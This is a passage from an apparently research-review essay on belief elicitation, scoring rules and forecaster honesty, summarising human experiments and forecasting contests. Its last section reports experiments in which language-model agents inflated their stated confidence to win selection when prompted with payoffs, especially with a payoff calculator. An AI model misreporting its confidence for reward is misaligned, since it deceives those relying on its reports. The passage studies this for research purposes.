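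Participants misreported the probability they were given 41.5% of the time, and the rate didn't fall over the ten rounds. The error rate was 24.6% when the probability was 0.5 and 52.8% otherwise. Only 15% of participants reported it correctly in every round. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, had given an error rate above 40% and the same 15% figure as the published article.

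Few of the errors were accidental clicks. False reports differed from the true probability by 0.167 on average. Even if we count every report within 0.05 of the true probability as correct, 40.6% of the reports on probabilities other than 0.5 are wrong. Of the false reports on those probabilities, 53.7% were between the true figure and one half, 32.6% were farther from one half than the true figure, and the rest were on the wrong side of one half. Danz and colleagues estimate that the average report on a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 was 29% of the way from the true figure to one half, so people reported 0.8 as about 0.71 on average.

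A manager who buys only if the report is at least 0.75 would reject the stock on that average report. She also couldn't correct the reports with a formula, because many are exact and others are far off.

### Withholding the payoffs

Danz and colleagues want payment rules to be *behaviourally incentive compatible*, meaning that the incentives should lead real participants to tell the truth. They propose two weak requirements. First, people should report more truthfully when they know the incentives than when they don't. Second, when people choose directly among the payoffs, most should pick the one best according to the theory.

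To test whether knowing the incentives makes people report more truthfully, the experimenters hid the payoffs from another 60 participants. The prize and the chances of winning it were the same, and these participants were also told that an accurate guess would serve them best. They could ask for the formula at the end, and one did. The share of false reports fell to 21.7%, and half of the participants were truthful in every round.

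Three more groups received different information. One had all the details and a calculator that showed, for any belief they entered, the overall chance of winning with each possible report. Another started with no details but saw, after each round, the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The last read the short verbal description of the lottery, without any figures.

| What participants knew about the payoffs | Participants | False reports, all probabilities | Probability of 0.5 | Other probabilities | Other probabilities, too near one half | Other probabilities, too extreme |
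|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 60 | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full details and a calculator | 59 | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 60 | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Verbal description | 60 | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Feedback after each round, rounds 1–2 | 60 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
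| Feedback after each round, rounds 9–10 | 60 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

When the probability was one half, the payoff details made almost no difference to the rate of false reports. At other probabilities they more than doubled it, and most of the increase came from reports that were too close to one half.

The feedback group fits the theory least well, since its members became less truthful as they learned what their reports earned. But their errors also differ from those of the group with full details. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of their reports on off-centre probabilities were too extreme and only 8.7% were too near one half. One possible reason is that the feedback covered only the urn that chance had selected. Someone who keeps seeing red urns learns that high reports do well when the urn is red, but not what they would have earned had it been blue. These figures come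 from only two rounds, so they are less precise than the others.

Danz and colleagues then ran the same comparison online with the ordinary quadratic rule, again with 60 people in each group. The rate of false reports was 39.2% when participants saw the payoffs and 25.6% when they didn't. Risk aversion could explain some of this misreporting, because under that rule a risk-averse person does best by reporting something other than their true belief.

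### Choosing among the payoffs alone

To test the other requirement, Danz and colleagues removed beliefs from the task. They gave 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket. One pair offered a 100% chance of $8 on the red ticket and no chance on the blue, the next offered 99% and 19%, and so on through the payoffs of the binarized rule. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% (30% in another version) and the blue ticket otherwise. They only had to pick the pair that gave them the best overall chance of winning.

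Most participants did not choose the best pair of tickets. With a 20% chance of red, 50.6% chose tickets that were too evenly matched and 19.8% chose tickets that were too uneven, so at most 30% chose the best pair. With a 30% chance of red, at most 43% did.

This is a purer test of best response than the urn task, where a participant can be right by copying the number on the screen. Nobody told the ticket buyers which choice was best, and they could not find it by trying to be honest. Without that help, fewer people made the choice that theory predicts than in any version of the urn task. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review of such experiments, calls this a direct test and uses "indirect" for tests that look at reports made under the rule. It concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs are not behaviourally incentive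 compatible, and that their incentives discourage truthful reporting.

### Why reports move towards one half

Some participants misunderstood the task. Even without payoff figures to distract them, people misreported 20.3% of the off-centre probabilities, which is 38% of the rate with full details. The calculator removed roughly another quarter of the errors, which Danz and colleagues attribute to people being unable to combine the two chances of winning into one. That leaves 37% for other effects of the incentives. The split is rough because the calculator's effect is only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The calculator also seemed to help mainly people who scored high on a test of cognitive reflection.

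The figures on the screen could mislead a participant. If he moves the slider from 0.8 to 0.7, he loses 5 percentage points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. That looks worthwhile unless he remembers that red is four times as likely. A participant who ignored the odds and just added up the two chances would move the slider all the way to 0.5. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, point out that no incentive-compatible rule can avoid this. Near a belief of 0.8, a small step towards one half must gain four times as much if the urn is blue as it loses if the urn is red, or else the truth wouldn't be the best report.

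Others seem to have shaded their reports on purpose. In comments after the experiment, one participant explained that he was risk averse and had mostly stuck to 50%, because it gave him a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this choice, since both options were gambles for the same $8 and he could have had an 84% chance of winning. He apparently wanted a chance that didn't depend on the urn, and accepted a lower one to get it. The theory of the binarized rule rules out this preference, because it treats the urn and the lottery as a single gamble.

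Ordinary risk aversion explains little of the pattern. It shouldn't matter under the binarized rule, and participants who made cautious choices in a separate set of gambles were no more likely to misreport. The same was true in the online test of the quadratic rule, where risk aversion should matter. Such choices are a rather crude measure of risk aversion, though, so a weak connection could have gone undetected.

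The incentives were flat. Danz and colleagues paid for one of the three guesses in two of the ten rounds, so any single guess had a one in fifteen chance of counting. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 cost a participant about half a cent on average, and reporting 0.5 cost about five cents. By the square-root bound, tolerating losses this small permits large errors. But the incentives were just as flat for participants who couldn't see them, and those participants made half as many errors. Flat incentives also penalise a miss of 0.1 equally in both directions. They reduce the loss from giving in to a pull towards one half, but the pull itself must have another cause.

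A larger prize would make people more careful if they misreport because they ignore differences of a few cents. If they misreport because they like having even odds in both cases, a larger prize would increase both that attraction and the penalty for misreporting, and their reports would not change. Every laboratory treatment used an $8 prize, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

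Random error would explain some false reports in every group, and perhaps most of those at a probability of 0.5. But it can't explain the difference between groups, since they used the same slider to answer the same questions. The evidence that errors tend towards one half is less clear. Within the group that saw full details, errors towards one half were more common than errors towards the nearer extreme, but the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.058). The comparison between groups is much stronger, with 28.3% of off-centre reports too near one half in the group that saw full details and 5.8% in the group that saw no payoffs (p < 0.001).

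### Evidence from other experiments

The binarized rule had earned its reputation by outperforming the quadratic one. Hossain and Okui found in 2013 that it produced more accurate reports, and a 2020 replication by Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh supports this. In Healy and Kagel's list of earlier comparisons, the binarized rule never does worse than another rule. Results for the quadratic rule are mixed even when it is compared with no payment. It did better than no payment in a 2013 study by Armantier and Treich, and about equally well in a 2004 study by Offerman and Sonnemans. These findings are consistent with the Pittsburgh results. A rule can outperform another and still leave half the reports wrong, and researchers who compared two rules that both displayed their payoffs would not have found that hiding the payoffs did better than either.

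Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This guards against mistakes in the original analysis, but does not show how other people would behave on another screen. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment that would have helped with this, using the odds of the UK National Lottery as the known probabilities, but he recruited only 8 of the 140 participants he had hoped for at a conference.

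Healy and Kagel's results are the main evidence on the other side. They ran sessions over Zoom with students at Ohio State University, who answered questions both alone and in teams of two. Teammates had to agree on a number in a chat window, so the researchers could read what they believed and whether they planned to report something else. They tested the binarized rule on 122 people and hid the payoffs from 63. Another 122 used a price list, where each row offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated probability. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance should bet on it until the stated probability reaches 60%, and then switch. Healy and Kagel prove that the list works under weaker assumptions than the binarized rule, since a person only has to choose the better option in each row. The penalty for a misreport is also half as large under the list.

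| Correct reports by individuals | Binarized rule | Price list | Payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar with 12 red marbles out of 20 | 96.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| Coin toss | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.7% |

These error rates are far below those in Pittsburgh, and hiding the payoffs made little difference. The chats contain few attempts to game the rules. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 teams reported a number other than their stated belief at least once, compared with 3 of 61 under the price list. They seldom did so on easy questions. Healy and Kagel count such cases as evidence against a rule, but they attribute misreporting in general to confusion rather than manipulation. Some teams consulted the payoff display when they had no idea of the answer. One team, asked about the capital of Australia, raised its report from 90 to 100 after a member noticed that 100 seemed to give a higher chance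 of winning.

Both of these questions have answers at or near one half, where payoff details did least harm in Pittsburgh, so the results don't contradict the Pittsburgh findings at 0.2 and 0.8. The two laboratories also presented the task differently. Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number, while the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider beside payoff figures that changed with every move. Healy and Kagel suspect that those figures drew attention away from the probability, which appeared in small print. They tried a version of the Pittsburgh task online, with about 100 people in each of five treatments, and concluded that the results depend on the interface. They warn that this was not an exact replication, since the participants, pictures and payoff scale differed.

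The chats also show a weakness in the whole method, which can count honest mistakes as false reports. One student insisted that heads is always more likely than tails and wanted to report 60%. Her partner disagreed, and they settled on 55%. Another pair correctly counted 12 red marbles and 8 blue ones but agreed on 75%. An experimenter who saw only the numbers would call both reports false, though the student who wanted 60% was being honest. Such mistakes inflate the error rate in every group, but they don't explain why the rate rises when people see the payoffs.

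### Honesty when lying pays

Healy and Kagel also tested an improper rule on 60 people. It was the plain-distance rule, paid in chances of winning a prize. Someone who believes 0.6 has a 52% chance of winning if he reports 0.6 and a 60% chance if he reports 1. The screen was the same as for the binarized rule, but nobody told the participants which report was best.

Working alone, 89.8% of participants reported that the chance of a red marble was 60%. Only two reported 100%, the best response. In teams, everyone reported 60%. One participant who had clearly worked out that reporting 100% paid best still agreed to a partner's suggestion of 30% on another question.

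If nine people in ten tell the truth even when it lowers their chance of winning, their honesty under a proper rule such as the binarized one is no evidence that they are maximising anything. The ticket experiment supports this, since people who had only the payoffs to guide them mostly chose badly. Participants seem to report the number they believe because someone asked for it.

This default honesty helps a manager who uses a proper rule, but it would mislead her if she used an improper rule and relied on best response to decode the reports. Under the cubed-distance rule, she expects the analyst to shade his reports, so if he honestly reports 0.8, she will wrongly infer that his true belief is 0.94. Honesty in these experiments cost participants a few percentage points of one small prize, and they had no commission or reputation at stake.

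### Advice and simpler questions

If payoff figures distort people's reports, an experimenter can leave the figures out and tell participants that honesty pays best. The binarized rule has the advantage of making this true for risk-averse people too. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about asking people to trust a formula they can't see. As a compromise, they described it in words, which worked nearly as well as hiding all the payoff information. Healy and Kagel recommend a similar approach, in which the instructions explain a price list once and the decision screen leaves it out.

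The advice alone does not ensure truthful reporting. Every group in Pittsburgh received it, including the one that misreported 41.5% of the time. Participants seem to follow it only as long as no figures on the screen appear to contradict it.

The same difficulty arises with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which is similar to the price list except that people state the switching point directly. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that false reports increased when participants learned how the method determined their pay, and attributed this to misunderstanding. In an online experiment, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared this method and the binarized rule with asking people without paying them for their answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, reports that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods don't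 always produce better data.

How a method is presented can also help people see what is in their interest. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, by Hao and Houser (2012), compares two versions of a method proposed by the economist Edi Karni. Participants declare a number in one version, and in the other they decide when to drop out as a clock counts upwards. Healy and Kagel list the clock as the better of the two.

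Danz and colleagues suggest paying people only for naming the more likely event, or asking whether their belief is above or below a relevant cutoff. The rewards for the right answer can then be much steeper, as under the V-shaped rule. A manager with one decision to make might therefore get more reliable answers by asking whether the probability exceeds 0.75 than by asking what it is. Danz and colleagues didn't test such a question against the binarized rule with known probabilities, so the advantage remains a conjecture.

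Danz and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a repeat of Niederle and Vesterlund's arithmetic contest with students in California. When the payoffs were hidden, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had done equally well. When the payoffs were visible, the gap was 4 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original study, which used a simple bonus for guessing one's rank, also found men more confident. Danz and colleagues conclude that showing the payoffs concealed a real difference between the sexes. However, the groups had only 74 and 68 people, and the two gaps differ by 11 points with a standard error of about 8, so chance alone could have produced the difference.

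### When people have to work out the belief

The contest is closer to the analyst's situation because the students weren't given a probability. The later guesses in the urn task are also closer, because participants had to combine the odds with the colour of the balls they had seen. Excluding cases where a ball revealed which urn it was, only 6.9% of those reports matched the answer from Bayes' rule. The experimenters couldn't tell whether a participant who gave a different answer was misreporting or had miscalculated and reported the result honestly.

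They therefore counted reports that missed the correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. With full payoff details, 33% of reports did, compared with 25–28% in most of the other groups. The effect was smaller than when participants only had to copy the probability, because so many people now got the answer wrong anyway. The payoff details still had a clear effect on how often people reported exactly 50%. When the correct answer was between 0.15 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.85, people with full details did so in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for people without them.

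Healy and Kagel found the same shift from misreporting to mistakes. After one marble from the jar, more than half of their teams gave the wrong probability under every rule, and after two marbles, more than nine in ten did. In the chats, teams struggled with the calculation and showed little sign of hiding an answer they had found.

Participants in all these tasks received their information for free. They could think harder, but they never had to decide whether to buy a signal, so the experiments don't test that half of the best response the theory requires of the analyst. Hiding the payoffs might even make that decision worse. An analyst who knows only that honesty pays best can report truthfully, but he can't work out that research would raise his expected payment from 0.75 to 0.84, so he can't tell whether it is worth its cost. Only Sun measured effort, by recording how long participants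 spent on each task. They spent the same amount of time whether or not they knew how they would be paid.

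## People who must gather the information first

The manager gains nothing from a payment rule that makes the analyst report honestly if the analyst has gathered no information. A few experiments require people to work before they answer, or at least measure their effort. Outside the laboratory, professional forecasters both gather information and report it, but they are usually not rewarded by a proper scoring rule.

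### Working for a signal

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, recruited 210 American students online and showed them ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A virtual coin toss had picked one box in each pair as the "actual" box, and participants had to say which it was. They could see one ball drawn from the actual box before answering, but only if they first correctly counted the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros.

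One group received a flat £3.25. Another received the same sum plus 20p for each correct box and minus 20p for each wrong one. This works like the V-shaped rule, because it pays only for naming the correct side of an even prior. Suppose one box has 80 yellow balls out of 100 and the other has 40. A participant who follows the colour of the ball is right 70% of the time and gains an average of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8p, while one who guesses gains nothing on average. A participant should therefore count the zeros if he would do it for less than 8p.

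As the theory predicts, paying for accuracy raised the share of participants who counted the zeros, by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 33). But many also counted them for a flat fee, when counting could not increase their pay. They may have been curious, or felt that they owed the experimenter some work. A manager who inferred from their choices how burdensome they found the counting would conclude that it was no burden at all.

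A third group bet on each other's choices. Each participant earned the difference between the share of other people who chose his box and the share expected in advance. If 82% chose a box that 60% were expected to choose, a participant who also chose it earned 22p. A ball from the actual box helps him predict what the others drew, so it is worth having even if nobody checks the right answer. These bets raised effort by 16 points over the flat fee, or 14 after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

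The bets work less well if other people shirk. In the example, if half the others skip the counting and choose boxes at the expected rates, the bonus for a correct choice falls from 20p to 10p and the value of the ball falls from 8p to 4p. If everyone else shirks, the ball is worth nothing.

Baillon and colleagues also consider people who would find one of the answers embarrassing. In their model, someone who would never give that answer has no reason to try to remember, so he answers without trying rather than lying about what he remembers. They then asked UK residents about breaches of Covid-19 guidance, and more people admitted to breaches when paid through the bets than when paid a flat fee. The theory predicts an increase, but nobody could check whether the extra admissions were true.

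### Payment for agreeing with other people

Bets on other people's answers also tempt people to agree on an answer without looking. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested an older scheme of this kind on online workers. The players took the part of children who had each received a sweet from the same house, either M&M's or gummy bears. The house was equally likely to be one that gave out M&M's 20% of the time or one that gave them out 70% of the time, so a player who received M&M's had reason to think that the others had too. Each player then told a clown which sweet they had. In the first version of the game, three people played 20 rounds, and the clown compared each player's claim with that of one other player.

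| | The other player claims M&M's | The other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| **Player claims M&M's** | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| **Player claims gummy bears** | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others tell the truth, a player does best to tell the truth too, and everyone averages $0.91 a round. But if they all claim M&M's every time, they all get $1.50. By the end, about 46% of the games had settled on always claiming M&M's, and no more than 5% on telling the truth. The players averaged $1.13 a round, so they earned more by lying than they would have if everyone had told the truth.

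Gao and colleagues tried to make collusion less attractive. When agreeing on either sweet paid the same, players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, which are slightly more common. The researchers then devised two payment rules for four players. Under one, identical claims were no longer an equilibrium, and under the other, identical claims paid only $0.15 each. Players settled on identical claims in hardly any games under these rules, but they never settled on the truth. In the last version, 411 people played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round.

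Unlike the other groups, this last group also couldn't see anyone else's claims, so the fixed payment may not fully explain its results. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that the players were simply given their sweets, which favours a fixed payment. If they had had to work to find out what they held, a fixed payment would have given them no reason to do so.

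The results contrast with Healy and Kagel's test of an improper rule, where nine people in ten stayed honest although exaggerating paid better. Those participants had little time to discover that it paid better, and nobody had told them they were allowed to say something false. Gao and colleagues' players had the payment table in front of them for 20 rounds and had read that they could claim either sweet. An analyst who does the same job for years is more like Gao and colleagues' players, so the manager shouldn't count on the honesty that people show when a rule is new to them.

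### Time, thought and online searches

In most studies of this kind, effort means thinking or looking things up. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, timed 470 online workers answering questions under three forms of payment. Some received a flat 20 cents for each part of the task. The others had a chance of winning 40 cents, under either the binarized rule or the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method.

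| | Flat fee | Binarized rule | Becker–DeGroot–Marschak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the whole study | 703 seconds | 907 seconds | 880 seconds |
| Correct answers when the probability was known | 59.5% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Average error when the probability was known (percentage points) | 11.3 | 11.3 | 12.8 |

The paid groups took about three minutes longer, mainly because they had to read how the payment worked and answer a quiz about it. On dice rolls and similar events, chance could explain all the differences in accuracy between the groups, but both paid methods improved accuracy among people without a college degree. Skill with probabilities mattered far more than payment. People who scored badly on a short test of this skill were 43 percentage points less likely to give the correct answer than otherwise similar people.

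The payment rule had a clearer effect on questions that nobody could answer by simple arithmetic. Participants stated how sure they were of facts, such as which side West Virginia took in the American Civil War, and how likely another participant was to know them. Compared with the flat fee, the binarized rule reduced answers of exactly 50% by 8.5 points for the facts and 13.8 points for other people's knowledge. It also made people about nine points more likely to answer on the correct side of 50%.

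The analyst reports 50% when he has done no research, so Burdea and Woon's result may show that payment led people to think. The same rule pushed reports towards one half in Pittsburgh, but the students there only had to copy a probability, and the payoff figures gave them a reason to hesitate. Burdea and Woon described the rule in words and asked harder questions, so their participants had less to distract them and more to gain from thinking.

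This benefit is not well established. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the same three methods online and found that both paid methods took more time and effort, and that the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors.

The promise of a reward for honesty may be enough to make people take more care. Lehmann's review describes a 2011 experiment in which Shaw, Horton and Chen compared several ways of paying online workers to judge content. Lehmann reports that workers were more accurate when told that honest answers would earn them the most, without an explanation of the formula. These workers also had to think about how their peers would answer, so the extra thought may have helped as much as the promise did. Most of the other schemes had weak effects.

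When the answer is on the internet, people who are paid for accuracy may simply look it up. Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2022), in *Incentives, search engines, and the elicitation of subjective beliefs*, ran experiments in a representative online survey. Paying for accuracy didn't change people's estimates of average earnings for different professional degrees, but it improved their estimates of public spending on schools. The improved answers clustered at particular values, which suggests that people had searched for them. Merely encouraging people to use a search engine had very similar effects. Grewenig and colleagues see the searching as a drawback because a survey is supposed to find out what people already believe, but a manager who hires someone to do research would want them to search.

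An experiment by Karger and colleagues in 2021, which Lehmann also describes, comes closer to the analyst's job. They had 1,284 people make ten forecasts each and assigned them to three forms of payment. The first group received nothing extra for accuracy, the second was paid by a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and about as accurate as the second. It also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as the second. In 2025, Atanasov and colleagues got a similar result for unlikely events when they scored people against a combination of other people's forecasts.

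None of these experiments tests the whole model. Baillon and colleagues controlled what participants could learn, but asked them to name a box rather than state a probability. Gao and colleagues knew what each player had seen, but the players hadn't had to work to get that information. Karger and colleagues paid for forecasts and measured effort, but couldn't tell what anyone believed, so better forecasts could have come from more research or from more candid reports.

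An experimenter could fill the gap with the same boxes by telling participants what is in them and asking for the probability that the actual box is the one with more yellow balls. A participant should report 2/3 after a yellow ball and 1/4 after a blue one. If the highest and lowest payments differ by 40p, seeing the ball is worth 8p under the V-shaped rule and less than 2p under the quadratic rule. If people best-respond, many more of them should count the zeros under the V-shaped rule, but only the quadratic rule gives them a reason to report 2/3 rather than, say, 0.9.

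### Contests for the top rank

Forecasting contests often give a prize to whoever has the best score. This gives forecasters a reason to misreport even if the score is proper. Suppose two analysts both believe that a stock will rise with probability 0.8, and the one with the higher quadratic score wins. If both are honest, they tie and each has an even chance of winning. If one reports 0.81 instead, he has the better score whenever the stock rises, so he expects to win 80% of the time. The exaggeration lowers his expected score by only 0.0001. His rival then has a reason to report 0.82, and the exaggeration continues until both report 1.

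With more contestants, some will do better by backing the less likely outcome. Suppose twenty analysts share the belief of 0.8 and ties are settled by lot. If they all report 1, each has a 5% chance of the prize. One who reports 0 instead wins outright if the stock falls, which has a 20% chance. Analysts stop gaining from switching when sixteen report 1 and four report 0, because the sixteen split an 80% chance of the prize and the four split a 20% chance, leaving each analyst with 5%. All twenty are then best-responding, but none reports the shared belief of 0.8. The average of their reports happens to be 0.8, but a manager who listens only to the winner will always hear a forecast of 0 or 1.

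Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of competition in 2007 and found that forecasters who care about beating their rivals should report more extreme probabilities than they believe. The manager may not need the competition. Lehmann cites Ottaviani and Sørensen's point that once the outcome is fully known, a principal gains nothing by making one forecaster's reward depend on what the others said.

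If there has to be a single prize, the organiser can make the contest truthful by awarding it by lottery. Witkowski and co-authors proposed contests of this type. With two analysts whose scores S<sub>A</sub> and S<sub>B</sub> lie between 0 and 1, analyst A wins with probability

½ + ½(S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>B</sub>).

An agent can't change his rival's score, so he does best by maximising his own expected score, which under a strictly proper rule means reporting his belief. Suppose he rightly believes an event has probability 0.8, and his rival, who has done no research, reports 0.5. He wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.75) = 54.5% if he reports 0.8, but 52.5% if he reports 1.

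The drawback is that the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than the worse one. Witkowski and co-authors deal with this by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the analyst has the same advantage on every event and the events are independent, he wins the prize about 82% of the time after 100 events and more than 99% of the time after 1,000. Reporting honestly remains his best strategy as long as learning about one event tells him nothing about the others.

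A lottery on a single event also gives contestants little reason to do the research. With two analysts, doing the research raises a contestant's chance of winning the prize by 4.5 percentage points. With twenty, it raises that chance by less than half a point, because each contestant's score counts for only a twentieth of the prize. The prize would then have to be worth almost nine units to cover a research cost of 0.04.

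### Reputation and complaints

Economic forecasters usually publish their predictions and hope to win clients by seeming well informed. In 2006, Ottaviani and Sørensen compared this motive with the incentive to win a contest. In their account, a winner-take-all contest makes forecasters' predictions differ too much, while concern for reputation can pull them towards what everyone already expects.

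The second effect pulls forecasts toward the common view. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and a forecaster's own research points to 4%. If the research deserves as much weight as the common view, his honest forecast is 3%. If he announces 3%, clients who think he is honest will work out that his research pointed to 4%, and will later judge its quality by how close growth comes to 4%. But he expects growth of 3%. He would like them to think his research pointed to 3%, so he announces 2.5%.

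This works only while the clients believe he reports truthfully. Once they expect him to bias his forecasts, they correct for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in equilibrium the forecasts are then vague instead of biased, so the clients lose information that they can't recover by correcting for bias.

Sometimes a forecaster will be around to collect his reward only if one of the outcomes occurs. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who must estimate the chance that his firm will go bankrupt, and who won't be paid if it does. If he believes the chance is q and reports r under the quadratic rule, he expects

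(1 − q)(1 − r²),

because he collects nothing after a bankruptcy. His best report is zero, whatever he believes. The firm could avoid this by having someone outside it hold the money and pay him in either case.

In a 2008 study, Bickel and Kim compared The Weather Channel's forecasts with the actual weather and found that its low probabilities of rain were too high. One possible explanation is that forecasters face complaints, and people who get wet without warning are angrier than people who carry an umbrella for nothing. If a forecaster's penalty is quadratic but he minds missed rain four times as much as a false alarm, his best report has four times the odds he believes, so a belief of 5% becomes a forecast of 17%.

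### Telling lies from mistakes

Such a record, like that of the analyst who rated stocks at 0.7, doesn't show what caused it. If it rains on only 5% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 17% chance, he may believe the chance is 5% and raise the figure to avoid complaints. In that case he is lying, and the lie is his best response. But he may also be adding a margin out of habit, or honestly overestimating the chance of rain. Similarly, the economist who announces 2.5% might be protecting his reputation or putting too little weight on his own research.

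A well-calibrated record can also mislead. If half of all stocks rise, an analyst who gives each one a 0.5 probability of rising is perfectly calibrated, whether he skipped the research or did it and withheld the results. Two distortions can also cancel out. A forecaster whose reputation pulls him towards the consensus, while competition for a prize pushes him away from it, might end up close to the truth. We could then learn little from his record about what he would report if one of those rewards disappeared.

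To separate these cases, the manager needs to see more than forecasts and outcomes:

- **A second forecast from the same person.** If he gives 5% in an anonymous survey, or to a colleague who has to act on it, and 17% in public, then he doesn't believe 17%. If he gives 17% everywhere, he may be mistaken or following a habit.
- **A change in his rewards.** A forecaster who shades his reports to win a contest should stop when the contest ends. An honest mistake should not disappear on the same day. Here the manager needs similar forecasters whose rewards didn't change, in case the events themselves became easier to predict.
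- **The evidence he used.** If she has the output of his weather model, or the notes from his research, she can work out roughly what he ought to have believed. A large gap between that figure and his report doesn't prove that he lied, since he may have misread the evidence, but a small gap rules out most explanations.
- **A record of his work.** Hours spent and sources consulted can show whether an uninformative forecast followed from a lack of effort, as calibration can't.

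Even a second forecast can be false if the forecaster suspects that his employer will find out about it. It is more convincing if he stands to lose something by being wrong, for example if he has to bet his own money. The size of the bet will depend on how cautious he is, but if he bets against rain at odds that make sense only for someone who thinks rain is unlikely, his public forecast of 17% was probably not what he believed.

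## Language-model agents told how they will be paid

A manager can't easily change a human forecaster's rewards just to see what happens to his forecasts. With a language model, she only has to edit the prompt, so she can give the same model the same evidence under several payment rules and compare its answers. However, the model receives only a description of a payment, not money. In the experiments below, nobody trained the models on the payment rules in their prompts, so any response to those rules had to come from the prompt and the models' earlier training.

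### Competing for selection

Zhou and colleagues gave 200 web-search queries to six language-model agents. Each agent proposed documents and stated how likely those documents were to be relevant, and a coordinator used the documents from the two most confident agents. Two of the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B (both small models from Alibaba) and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers recorded each agent's confidence before telling it about any payoff and treated this as its belief. They then asked the same model for a final figure, keeping the documents and evidence fixed. In each request, they either mentioned no payoff, offered a benefit of 1 for selection, or offered that benefit plus a quadratic score between 0 and 1.

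Average stated confidence was 0.218 higher when agents were told they would be paid only for being selected than when the request mentioned no payoff, and 0.070 higher when their pay also depended on the score. Among agents whose initial confidence was too low to place them in the top two, 95.8% raised it above the cutoff when only selection was paid, and 51.6% did so when the score also counted.

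The score should have made the agents exaggerate less, but it gave them no reason to stay below the cutoff. Selection was worth 1, and a misreport can't lower the quadratic score by more than 1. An agent that starts at 0.30 and needs 0.71 gains 1 by claiming 0.71 and loses only 0.17. The score makes 0.71 its best claim, whereas without the score any claim from 0.71 to 1 would do equally well. So almost half of the eligible agents did not make a misreport that would have raised their payoff. Perhaps they didn't know how much confidence they needed, or read the mention of an accuracy score as a request to be honest.

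Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the initial figures are also an imperfect record of belief. When they asked again without mentioning a payoff, the answers differed from the initial figures by 0.185 on average, though no eligible agent crossed the cutoff. When the payoff included selection and the score, the average difference was 0.225, so most of that difference may have had nothing to do with payment. The rise in average confidence is better evidence of strategic reporting, because random changes of mind would mostly cancel out.

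The agents' initial probabilities were also inaccurate. Their average squared error was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always reporting 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's error was only 0.138, but the two Qwen3 models had errors above 0.5. A payment rule that makes such agents report their initial probabilities unchanged makes them truthful in the researchers' sense, but the coordinator still receives inaccurate probabilities.

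### Adding a payoff calculator

In other runs, the agents could call a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every report on a menu. The calculator didn't mark the best report, and the model still decided what to send. Zhou and colleagues used the calculator to compare the uncompensated rule (selection plus the score) with two rules that subtract the benefit of selection, as Boutilier proposed. One of these two rules also credits a selected agent with its own result and charges it for displacing a rival.

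| Payment | Calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff | Reports with the highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.185 | 0% | – |
| Selection only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% | – |
| Selection and score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% | – |
| Selection and score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| Score, with the benefit subtracted | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% | 93.7% |
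| The same, with the credit and charge for displacement | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% | 86.7% |

Under the uncompensated rule, the agents with the calculator were less truthful than those without it. We should expect this if the calculator helped them maximise their pay, because the best response under this rule is often a lie. When Zhou and colleagues had a program pick the highest-paying report for every agent, the average distance from the initial figures was 0.354. The models' average distance was much closer to that with the calculator than without it. As a result, the coordinator never chose the same two agents in the same order as it would have from their initial figures.

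But the prompts in the runs with the calculator also included the rivals' reports, which showed the exact figure an agent had to beat. They included the agent's own initial confidence too, so it could stay consistent by copying that number. Some agents may therefore have crossed the cutoff because the prompt revealed where it was, and not because of the payoff figures. To measure the effect of the calculator alone, the researchers would have to give the agents the same prompt with and without it.

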